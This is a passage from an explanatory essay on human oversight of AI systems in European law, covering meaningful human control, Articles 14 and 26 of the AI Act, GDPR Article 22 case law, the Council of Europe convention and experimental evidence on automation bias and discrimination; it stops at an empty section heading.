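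A monitor may also see patterns that a conscientious reviewer misses. Suppose a faulty update makes the benefits software suspend 75 people a day just because they moved house. Each of the 75 reviewers sees about one such case a day, and it may look odd but defensible. A monitor watching the totals would see suspensions jump and could disable the rule for everyone.

But gates work better for suspensions when staff are absent. If the reviewers are ill, a suspension that needs their approval does not happen and the claimant keeps getting paid, whereas a suspension that takes effect unless they object goes ahead. For new claims the opposite default is better, because someone waiting for a first payment to be approved may go without food. A developer should therefore choose the default separately for each action, according to which mistake would do less harm if no reviewer were available.

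One person can do both jobs. For example, the caseworker who approves suspensions may also be expected to notice if the software is biased. Baum and Laux warn that combining the jobs can compromise the critical distance that oversight requires. They suggest having someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to explain what makes a person's involvement amount to control. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate about autonomous weapons, where the British campaign group Article 36 popularised it from 2013. Supporters of the idea argued that a soldier who presses "fire" on a computer's instruction, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

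*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) developed the idea into a theory with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. A counterexample is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background. Its answers were usually right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

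Similarly, the benefits software might treat frequent changes of address as a sign of fraud. This could catch some real fraud, but the software would also flag a woman who kept moving to escape a violent partner. A caseworker would see her situation as a reason not to suspend her payment. The software does not track that reason if it would give her the same score whether or not she was fleeing violence.

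**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. Suppose the developer's engineers know the fraud scores are unreliable for self-employed people but assume checking them is the office's job, and the caseworker knows she is responsible for suspensions but believes the scores are accurate. Then nobody meets the tracing condition, even though people are involved at every stage.

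Neither condition requires anyone to act, or even watch, all the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss aircraft systems that steer planes away from a collision. Pilots defer to the system by default in split-second emergencies, although they can override it. Their responsibility therefore begins before the flight, when they should check, or have someone else check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do. On this theory, humans can stay in control for hours without touching anything, as long as the system keeps responding to the right reasons and someone still understands it.

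The theory has limits as a guide for lawmakers. Under the theory, a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. An office that wanted to save money by rejecting valid claims could use software that tracked that aim perfectly, so claimants would still need rights against the office. The theory also doesn't specify whose reasons count in a given case or how reliably the system must respond to them. A regulator would have to settle both questions before inspecting any system.

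*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents, which take many small actions to reach a goal. Approving each action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, while periodic reviews would catch some harms too late. The paper proposes that, before the agent starts, people set out rules, values and conditions for calling in a human, and revise them after seeing what the agent did.

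They distinguish immediate reasons, such as a driver's reason to brake now, from broader ones, such as her plan to get home safely. Software can respond well to immediate reasons and badly to broader ones. The benefits software might correctly suspend every claim with a missing document and still work against the city's aim of keeping families housed. Advance instructions can state that aim, but they cannot cover every situation, so people still need a way to step in.

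### Which readings are workable?

Requiring a person to approve every output is coherent for decisions that can wait, but not as a rule for all AI. It is practical where a mistake would be serious and the decisions are few, as with the 600 suspensions and reductions. Continuous watching is coherent and takes fairly few resources, but people are bad at sustaining the attention it requires. The power to step in is coherent once it has a time limit, and a few trained people can exercise it over a large system.

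Uninterrupted control could also coherently mean the power to decide whether to use AI at all and to withdraw it. This requires little from day to day, apart from the staff or backup system needed to make withdrawal realistic. But a council could review its software every January and still let 60 wrong decisions a day go through until the next review.

"Uninterrupted" best fits the power to step in, because people can hold that power continuously even though they cannot concentrate continuously. The benefits office could combine this power with approval of each suspension. In both cases the developer has to decide what the system does while people are absent or taking over.

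### When stopping is dangerous

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to stop "in a safe state". Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a smart insulin pump. Since shutting the pump down would leave the patient without insulin, its safe state would usually be delivering a basic dose that a doctor had already set.

The benefits software needs a safe state too. Halting everything would stop payments as well as suspensions. The office could instead continue the last approved payments and freeze new suspensions until someone finds the fault. The office would overpay some people, but it could recover part of that money later, whereas a family might not get its home back after an eviction.

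Some systems, such as one flying an aircraft, cannot safely stop immediately. Handing control to a person may also be dangerous. The EDPS cites research showing that people do badly when they must take over at the last minute, as the pilots did before an Air France crash. Where possible, the developer should have the system warn people early and keep working until someone is ready to take over.

A person who takes over from an AI system may be more dangerous than the system. Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control, noting that drunk driving would not be a problem for a self-driving car. If that car let a drunk passenger take the wheel at any time, it would always be under human control, but other people on the road would be less safe. A right to intervene therefore needs limits on who may use it and when.

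## What human oversight does European law require?

European law mostly requires that people be able to step in, not that they approve or watch everything. The main rule, Article 14 of the AI Act, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can supervise and overrule them. It will apply to hiring tools and the other uses in Annex III from December 2027. Data protection law also restricts decisions made entirely by software, and courts have had to decide how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention has no explicit rule on human oversight, although early drafts did.

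### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* page marks any passages that the Digital Omnibus changed, and this article has none. The tool that ranks job applicants is again the example.

Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The provider must meet this duty before the sale, but the oversight happens afterwards, so the provider can't count its engineers' careful work as human oversight. For example, a recruiter who uses a tool to rank people must have real powers over it while it is ranking them.

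Under paragraph 2, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The firm therefore still has to fix its training data, even if the recruiter oversees the system.

Article 14(3) lets the provider use either or both of two kinds of measure. It can build measures into the product where that is technically feasible, such as a lock that holds back rejection emails until a recruiter confirms them. It can also specify measures for the employer to carry out, such as reading a random sample of rejected CVs every week. The second kind costs the provider almost nothing and fails if the employer is short of staff, but the article does not rank one above the other. The measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context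 of use.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do:

- **Understand and monitor the system.** The recruiter should know that the firm tested the tool only on applications for office jobs, and should be able to spot a sudden fall in the number of women it shortlists.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** This is the weakest item. The overseer must be able to stay aware that people tend to over-rely on a machine's output, but the provider doesn't have to show that recruiters actually resist the tendency. A warning on the screen might be enough.
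- **Interpret the output.** A score of 72 could mean a 72% chance of doing the job well, or a better match than 72% of the other applicants. A recruiter who confuses the two will misjudge people.
- **Override it.** "In any particular situation", the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal requires some planning, because the firm must keep a rejected application in a form that the recruiter can restore.
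- **Stop it.** A stop button or something similar must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. For the hiring tool, that probably means leaving every application pending and sending no rejections.

The provider has to enable all of these only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a stadium's cameras wrongly match 50 spectators a season to a list of banned fans, and a guard misses one wrong match in five. With one guard, the stadium turns away ten innocent people. If a second, equally careful guard checks independently, the number falls to two. Separate confirmation is essential because the number would stay at ten if she went along with her colleague's confirmation.

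EU or national law can drop the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer at the University of Cagliari, calls this disappointing because these uses most endanger human rights. Amoroso (2026), in *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard*, still finds a useful general principle in the two-person rule, that one reviewer may not be enough where errors are especially serious.

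### What "effective" and "proportionate" give up

Article 7 of the European Parliament's 2020 draft would have required high-risk technology to be built in a way that "guarantees full human oversight at any time". The AI Act requires only that people be able to oversee the system effectively. A provider still complies if nobody monitors the system for an hour, as long as the means of oversight are there.

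Replacing "full" with "effective" means that oversight no longer has to cover everything a system does. A recruiter who reads 50 of a tool's 800 rankings does not oversee all of its work, but those 50 may be enough to reveal a serious fault. The Act's wording is arguably better in one respect, because reviewers who click "approve" on every file might provide full oversight in a formal sense, but hardly effective oversight.

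The word "proportionate" in Article 14 is a larger concession. Parliament's draft would have let people regain full control of any high-risk system when they needed it, but Article 14 lets a provider argue that a particular form of control makes no sense for its product. That argument would be reasonable for software that balances an electricity grid in milliseconds, because an engineer could not usefully approve or reverse each adjustment, though she could still monitor the grid and switch to a backup.

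The hiring firm should not be able to rely on the same wording to claim that explaining each ranking is too much to ask of a cheap product. Paragraph 3 bases proportionality on risk, autonomy and context, and doesn't mention cost.

The override clause restores some of what Parliament wanted. Its phrase "in any particular situation" lets the overseer decide whether an override is needed, at least where one is appropriate. Axel Voss's phrase "when needed" did not specify who would make that decision.

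### What the employer must do

A provider can supply every tool on the list without anyone being assigned to oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, employers and other deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

The important words are "authority" and "support". The Polish employment advisers whose managers banned overrides would have lacked authority, and a recruiter with one hour to check 800 rankings arguably lacks support. But deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources, and the article sets no minimum time per case or number of reviewers, so an inspector would have to argue from its general wording.

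Article 26 also makes the power to stop a duty in some cases. Suppose an employer notices that the tool has shortlisted nobody over 55 in three months, although many have applied. If the employer has reason to think that the tool may endanger people's rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the tool and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The employer may no longer have another way to fill its vacancies.

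An employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A public authority must not use a high-risk system that should be registered in the EU database but is not.

The article partly makes up for the police exception to the two-person check. Police may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match from software that searches recorded footage. To search for a particular suspect, they must also request authorisation within 48 hours from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. They do not need this authorisation when first identifying a suspect from objective facts.

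### The unfinished standard

How much oversight is proportionate will depend heavily on a technical standard, because a provider that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply with the law. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it for comment on 7 August 2026, and comments closed on 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN describes it as mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

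According to the contents list that DIN published, the draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has a clause on reaction time, where a provider would have to consider whether a person can notice a problem, decide and act before the harm is done. Another clause deals with systems for which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which Parliament's phrase "at any time" seems to exclude.

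The draft goes further than Article 14 on automation bias, with clauses on both awareness of it and testing for it. For face recognition and similar systems, it covers ways to keep reviewers independent of each other and to block matches that nobody has reviewed. All of this may change before the final version.

Standards committees are an odd place to decide how much human control people are entitled to, because they consist mostly of technical experts, many from industry, and meet in private. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work on AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). DIN sells the draft standard on human oversight from €105.20, which is harder for a small claimants' group to afford than for a software company.

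The European Commission's guidance is also incomplete. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk, but leave the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. None of these guidelines will be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the drafts, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. So the hiring firm can't avoid the rules by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final decision.

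### Decisions that nobody has made

The main restriction on automated decisions in data protection law is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or job application can qualify, but a recruiter's involvement can take a hiring decision outside the restriction because the decision may no longer be solely automated.

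An organisation may automate such a decision in only three cases: if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. A benefits office would normally need such a law, because it has no contract with claimants, and people who depend on the money can't freely refuse consent.

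The duty falls on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. The consultant Bas Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, stresses that this is so whoever built the software. An employer can make its supplier responsible for documentation and accuracy tests, but the supplier cannot provide someone inside the employer's organisation to look at the result before it affects anyone.

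That is usually right, but the Court of Justice complicated it in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, had given a bank a score predicting whether a woman would repay her debts, and the bank refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA for details, it told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

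The judges held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to lend. The German court that referred the case said a poor score almost always led to refusal. If only the bank's refusal counted, the woman would have had nobody to ask how the score worked, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank did not know. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so organisations must comply even if nobody complains.

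A company that supplies scores can therefore be bound even though another company makes the final decision. This does not apply to every developer. SCHUFA held the woman's data and calculated the score for its own business. A firm that sells ranking software for an employer to run on the employer's computers may never handle an applicant's data, and one that hosts the tool for the employer often acts only on the employer's instructions. The court also did not define "strongly" with a figure. A bank that follows the score 99% of the time is surely covered, but it is unclear whether one that follows it 70% of the time is.

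A human can easily be assigned to review the wrong stage of a decision. Suppose the hiring tool shortlists 128 of 800 applicants and the recruiter carefully reads those 128 files. She has no part in rejecting the other 672, so those decisions are solely automated on any natural reading. In 2018 Europe's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need to automate its first cut, but that is harder to argue for an employer with 800.

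### When a reviewer counts

The same authorities also say that a token gesture does not count as human review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam court of appeal applied this test to Uber and its rival Ola on 4 April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software found signs of fraud. The company said that employees in its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The court of appeal was not persuaded that the review was much more than symbolic. Uber had not provided enough evidence of the reviewers' expertise or what they had done, and the drivers had no chance to give their side first.

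In the Ola case, the lower court found that the company's software docked drivers' pay for supposedly invalid trips without human intervention. On appeal, the judges ordered Ola to explain how it used "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers.

The court ruled against Uber even though the company had people in the process. In practice, an employer or platform therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did. A developer can help by recording what the reviewers opened, how long they spent and whether they changed anything.

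Those records are easy to misread, though. One of Hennis's tests is whether reviewers depart from the system's outcome often enough to show that they can. But if a system is wrong in one case out of 100, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 99% of the time, and so will a reviewer who never looks at the cases but overrides one in 100 by mistake. Planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch would distinguish the two.

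In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, traces the fine to a 2020 complaint by a French human rights group representing more than 170 drivers. Without human involvement, Uber's systems had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. This took place from 2018 to 2022, according to the trade site PPC Land. Hennis reports that the authority also found that Uber had failed to inform drivers about the automated decisions. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

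The size of the fine gives companies a strong reason to include a human reviewer. The case does little to clarify how thorough that person's review must be, because the authority found no review at all.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The contract, with an Austrian operator, was worth about €10 a month, and Dun & Bradstreet had run the check. The court held that a formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests. If a developer's software can't produce an intelligible explanation, the companies that use it can't give one.

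### Attempts to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, in a separate bill from the one that became the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new version would list the cases in which organisations may take solely automated decisions, instead of beginning with a person's right not to be subject to them. It would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

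The second change matters more. The employer with 800 applicants could no longer lose simply because its recruiters had time to read every application. Applicants would keep the right to ask for a human afterwards, but many of those 672 people would never use it. Supporters can answer that a company shouldn't have to prove that a human couldn't do a task before automating it. That argument is reasonable for a phone contract but weaker for a job.

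Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confines the general restriction on solely automated significant decisions to those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations can automate most other significant decisions if they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. But the Act puts part of the European case law into statute by treating a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

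### Does the Framework Convention require human oversight?

Article 8 of the Convention requires "oversight" in the sense of supervision by institutions, such as audits and review boards. In *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* (2025) and again in a 2026 article, Amoroso considers whether states must also ensure that a person can review or overrule individual decisions, and concludes that the text alone does not require it.

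Earlier drafts contained rights that the negotiators later removed. Stoyanova dates the removal to July 2023, but Amoroso finds that it was more gradual. The July draft dropped the right to human review but kept the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human instead of a machine. By December the negotiators had dropped that option too, leaving a bracketed mention of the "importance of human review/oversight", which they then deleted.

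In April 2024, the Parliamentary Assembly unanimously asked for human review to be restored, without success. Amoroso cites reports that the United States had opposed any binding language on human involvement.

Article 15 now requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" for people when AI significantly affects their human rights. The article does not mention human oversight, but the explanatory report, the official commentary published with the treaty, gives oversight as its example of such a guarantee, including human review before or after a decision.

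The weight of that example depends on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, lawyers read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 32 lets them use other material, such as records of the negotiations, only to confirm that reading or to settle the meaning when that reading is unclear or absurd.

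Amoroso places the explanatory report under Article 32 because it expressly states that it is not an "authoritative interpretation" of the treaty. There is a good case for treating it instead as part of the "context" under Article 31, which would give it much more weight, since government experts wrote it and no state seems to have objected. Under Article 32, lawyers may still consult the report because the wording of Article 15 is so vague, but it only recommends what guarantees "should" include. Amoroso concludes that human oversight is the preferred way to comply with Article 15, not a compulsory one.

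Amoroso also derives a duty to ensure human oversight from states' positive obligations. The European Court of Human Rights requires governments to regulate activities that foreseeably endanger people's rights. AI systems make strange errors that developers may not anticipate, and Amoroso argues that a person can catch many of them because people, unlike machines, understand what a decision means. He thinks technical checks cannot currently replace this judgement. If so, a state that allows AI to make serious decisions without human oversight breaches its obligations by omitting an indispensable protection.

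The first half of the argument is convincing because it doesn't depend on the contested claim that machines understand nothing, only on the claim that people and machines tend to make different mistakes. The second half is open to question because he cites no evidence that a person in the loop can prevent or limit the harm in most cases. The Strasbourg court also usually leaves governments some choice of means, so a state could argue that strict testing and a quick appeal protect claimants better than a caseworker who approves everything. To defeat that defence, a lawyer would need evidence that human oversight works and that the alternatives don't.

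Amoroso wants human overseers to know how a system tends to fail, and he wants organisations to give them time and not punish them for disagreeing with the system. He notes that neither Article 14 nor the explanatory report explicitly covers the last condition, although Article 26 of the AI Act partly addresses it by requiring that overseers have "authority" and "support".

He also points out that the explanatory report and recital 73 of the AI Act both envisage, in almost the same words, "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" where appropriate. This is the closest either instrument comes to the campaigners' demand that people never lose control of a machine. In both, it appears in the explanatory material, not in the binding articles.

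| Regime | Who has the duty | When control applies | What the human must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The provider, for design; the deployer, for staffing and use | While a high-risk system is in use; for Annex III uses, from December 2027 | Understand and monitor the system, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs, override them and stop the system, as far as proportionate |
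| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that controls the personal data, which can include a company supplying a decisive score | When a decision with legal or similarly significant effects would otherwise be solely automated | Change the decision after considering the relevant data; under the contract and consent exceptions, intervene at the person's request |
| Framework Convention, Article 15 | States that have ratified, once the treaty is in force | When AI significantly affects someone's human rights | Nothing specific; the explanatory report recommends human review before or after the decision |

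## Does human control protect people's rights in practice?

European rules on human oversight assume that people who check a system's output will notice and correct its errors. In experiments, people often miss these errors and sometimes add their own. But there is also good evidence that professionals with real discretion can protect people better with an algorithm's help than alone.

### Are people and AI better together?

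*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It compares results using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.64). But people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (−0.23), and the gap was slightly larger for choices between fixed options, such as granting or refusing a loan (−0.27). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a caseworker or recruiter would.

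People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one group of experiments, people identified 81% of bird photographs correctly and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people managed 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

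Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI in 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone (0.53), but people and AI together again did worse than whichever of them did better alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI by itself. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the figures may contain some errors.

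This is a problem for supporters of human oversight, because AI will outperform people at more tasks as it improves, and giving a person the final say on such tasks has tended to make results worse. However, both analyses measured performance rather than the protection of rights. Suppose software wrongly refuses 3% of claims, nearly all of them from immigrants, and caseworkers raise the total to 4% but spread the mistakes evenly. Performance would be worse by the measure used in the analyses, but a discrimination lawyer might not consider the outcome worse.

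People can go wrong by ignoring good advice or by following bad advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which some doctors could consult a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review that describes the trial, the 50 doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors who could consult it gained little from advice that was better than their own judgement.

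The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Hospitals would probably stop using a product that was wrong so often, so the figures do not predict what happens in practice. But they show that experience reduces automation bias without removing it.

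Sending people only the hardest cases does not ensure that they will catch the model's errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on the 122 questions a model was least confident about, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers helped people when the model was right but did not meaningfully help them when it was wrong. Splitting the question into smaller parts, without showing the model's answers, did not produce this imbalance. A benefits office that sends uncertain cases to a caseworker might therefore hide the software's recommendation until she has recorded her own view.

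### Do overseers prevent discrimination?

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to make decisions about defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened their racial disparity.

The European Commission's own researchers later tested human oversight with professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people working in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals earned more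 if they chose well.

About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic system, which discriminated, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. They showed no gender preference with the fair system and favoured men with the generic one. The generic system also pushed their choices against Italians, while the fair system did not reduce nationality bias. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the system's discrimination affected these professionals' choices even though they knew about the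 risk.

They often overrode the system, though, choosing an applicant whose grade was two points higher only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people override a fair system partly to suit their own prejudices. In their data, personal preferences had the same influence on choices with or without AI, so the fair system did not strengthen people's prejudices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The Commission's EU Policy Lab concluded in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

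People followed AI recommendations much more closely in a US experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 online participants to choose three of five job candidates to interview. Two were white men, two were equally qualified men who were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. For high-status jobs, when a moderately biased system favoured white candidates in about 74% of its recommendations, participants chose mostly white candidates 75% of the time. This rose to 90% when the system recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended none.

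The design may exaggerate the effect. Participants had four minutes to pick an odd number from four equally good candidates, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie. Most had little or no experience of hiring. But real recruiters also have to choose quickly between similar applicants, and even participants who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed their bias. In one survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

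Real recruiters did better in Denmark. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) examined 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters could check a list of AI-recommended candidates before searching for others themselves, or skip the list. The table shows how often women were selected relative to men, given the CVs available. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

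| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top-ranked candidates) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the AI's list | 0.85 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they then found themselves | 0.88 |

The recruiters partly corrected the AI's bias when they chose candidates from its list, and corrected more of it when they then searched for candidates on their own. However, they decided which lists to check, often based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill, so checking may not explain all of the difference between them and recruiters who skipped the lists. The study also counted whom recruiters contacted, not who got the job.

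The best evidence of a benefit comes from a randomised trial in US child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of social workers deciding which reports of possible abuse to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult an algorithm that scored a child's risk of going into foster care from 1 to 20, and they could disregard its score. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, with no increase in investigations. Social workers also investigated fewer Black children with low risk scores. Gaps in harm between ethnic and income groups appeared to halve, but the results were not statistically significant.

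The trial tested whether an algorithm helps social workers. It could not show whether they make the algorithm safer, because it had no group in which the software decided alone, which would have been neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimated that social workers with the tool would have outperformed the tool alone, but this estimate depends on their statistical model.

### Green's critique and "humanwashing"

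Green, now at the University of Michigan, went on to argue that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 policies for a 2022 article and found that the policies often gave people tasks they could not do reliably. Crick cites the article in his discussion of human control.

Green's larger, political objection is that an agency that can promise an official will check every result no longer has to show that its algorithm is accurate or fair enough to use. Because the promise reassures the public, the policy helps to "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms". If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency can blame the official. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

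The experiments support his doubts about individual reviewers quite well. The claim that oversight policies spread bad systems is harder to show, because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected without those policies. However, the GDPR does create an incentive, because a company may escape its restriction on automated decisions by adding a reviewer who does enough to satisfy a regulator.

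Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Humanwashing* that "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without describing what the person does. They coined the title by analogy with greenwashing, where a company exaggerates how green it is. In robotics, the phrase described a circuit in which information came from sensors and instructions went back to the machine. But when a friend keeps you "in the loop", you only receive information. A recruiter who gets a daily list of rejected applicants may be in the loop in this weaker sense.

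*Humanwashing* advises readers to ask what effect the person overseeing an AI system has and what evidence there is of that effect. This is a fair test, but the paper does not count how many companies would fail it.

Reviewers with the formal power to overrule an AI system may still be discouraged from doing so. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a hypothetical failure involving Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefits. The caseworker has the final say, but she may be short of time, and if she departs from the recommendation she may have to write a report for quality-control staff to check. She needs no such report if she agrees. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, similarly argues that workplaces penalise the person who overrides the system. She also cites a report that OpenAI fired several contractors who graded its chatbot's answers,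 for using AI to do the work.

### Can better conditions make oversight work?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures come from bad working conditions, and that training, time, authority and independent audits would fix them. Each part of this reply has some support, but some parts have stronger support than others.

Training has the least encouraging results. In the US hiring experiment, participants who first took a test of unconscious racial associations were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the difference could be due to chance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial, found that wrong advice made doctors less accurate even when they had AI training. The evidence on explanations is mixed.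 The 2026 meta-analysis linked them to better human performance, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that they do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers.

More time probably helps. When Jobindex's recruiters worked without AI, the ratio for women was 0.69 among the candidates they only viewed and 0.81 among those they contacted, whom they had usually examined more closely. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention explains the difference, but they did not vary the time available, so something else about the candidates might explain it.

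The case for giving reviewers authority to override an algorithm rests largely on the harm done where they lacked it, as in the Polish employment offices whose managers banned overrides. The child protection trial also suggests a good arrangement, in which social workers had full discretion, discussed cases in teams of about five, and had information about families that the algorithm lacked. The tool seemed to improve fairness more in larger teams. But no experiment described here compared reviewers with different levels of authority, so the effect of authority by itself is uncertain.

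Auditors can find patterns that are invisible in individual cases. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. But audits protect people only if the auditors are independent and someone acts on their findings. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 industry professionals for *Trust and Transparency in AI*, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve companies' compliance.

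Changing the reviewer's task has better support. The 2026 meta-analysis and the experiment with split questions both favour giving people and software different parts of a job over asking a person to approve a finished answer. In the benefits office, software could check income records while a caseworker finds out why a claimant missed a deadline. A developer has to plan for that division when designing the product.

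### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

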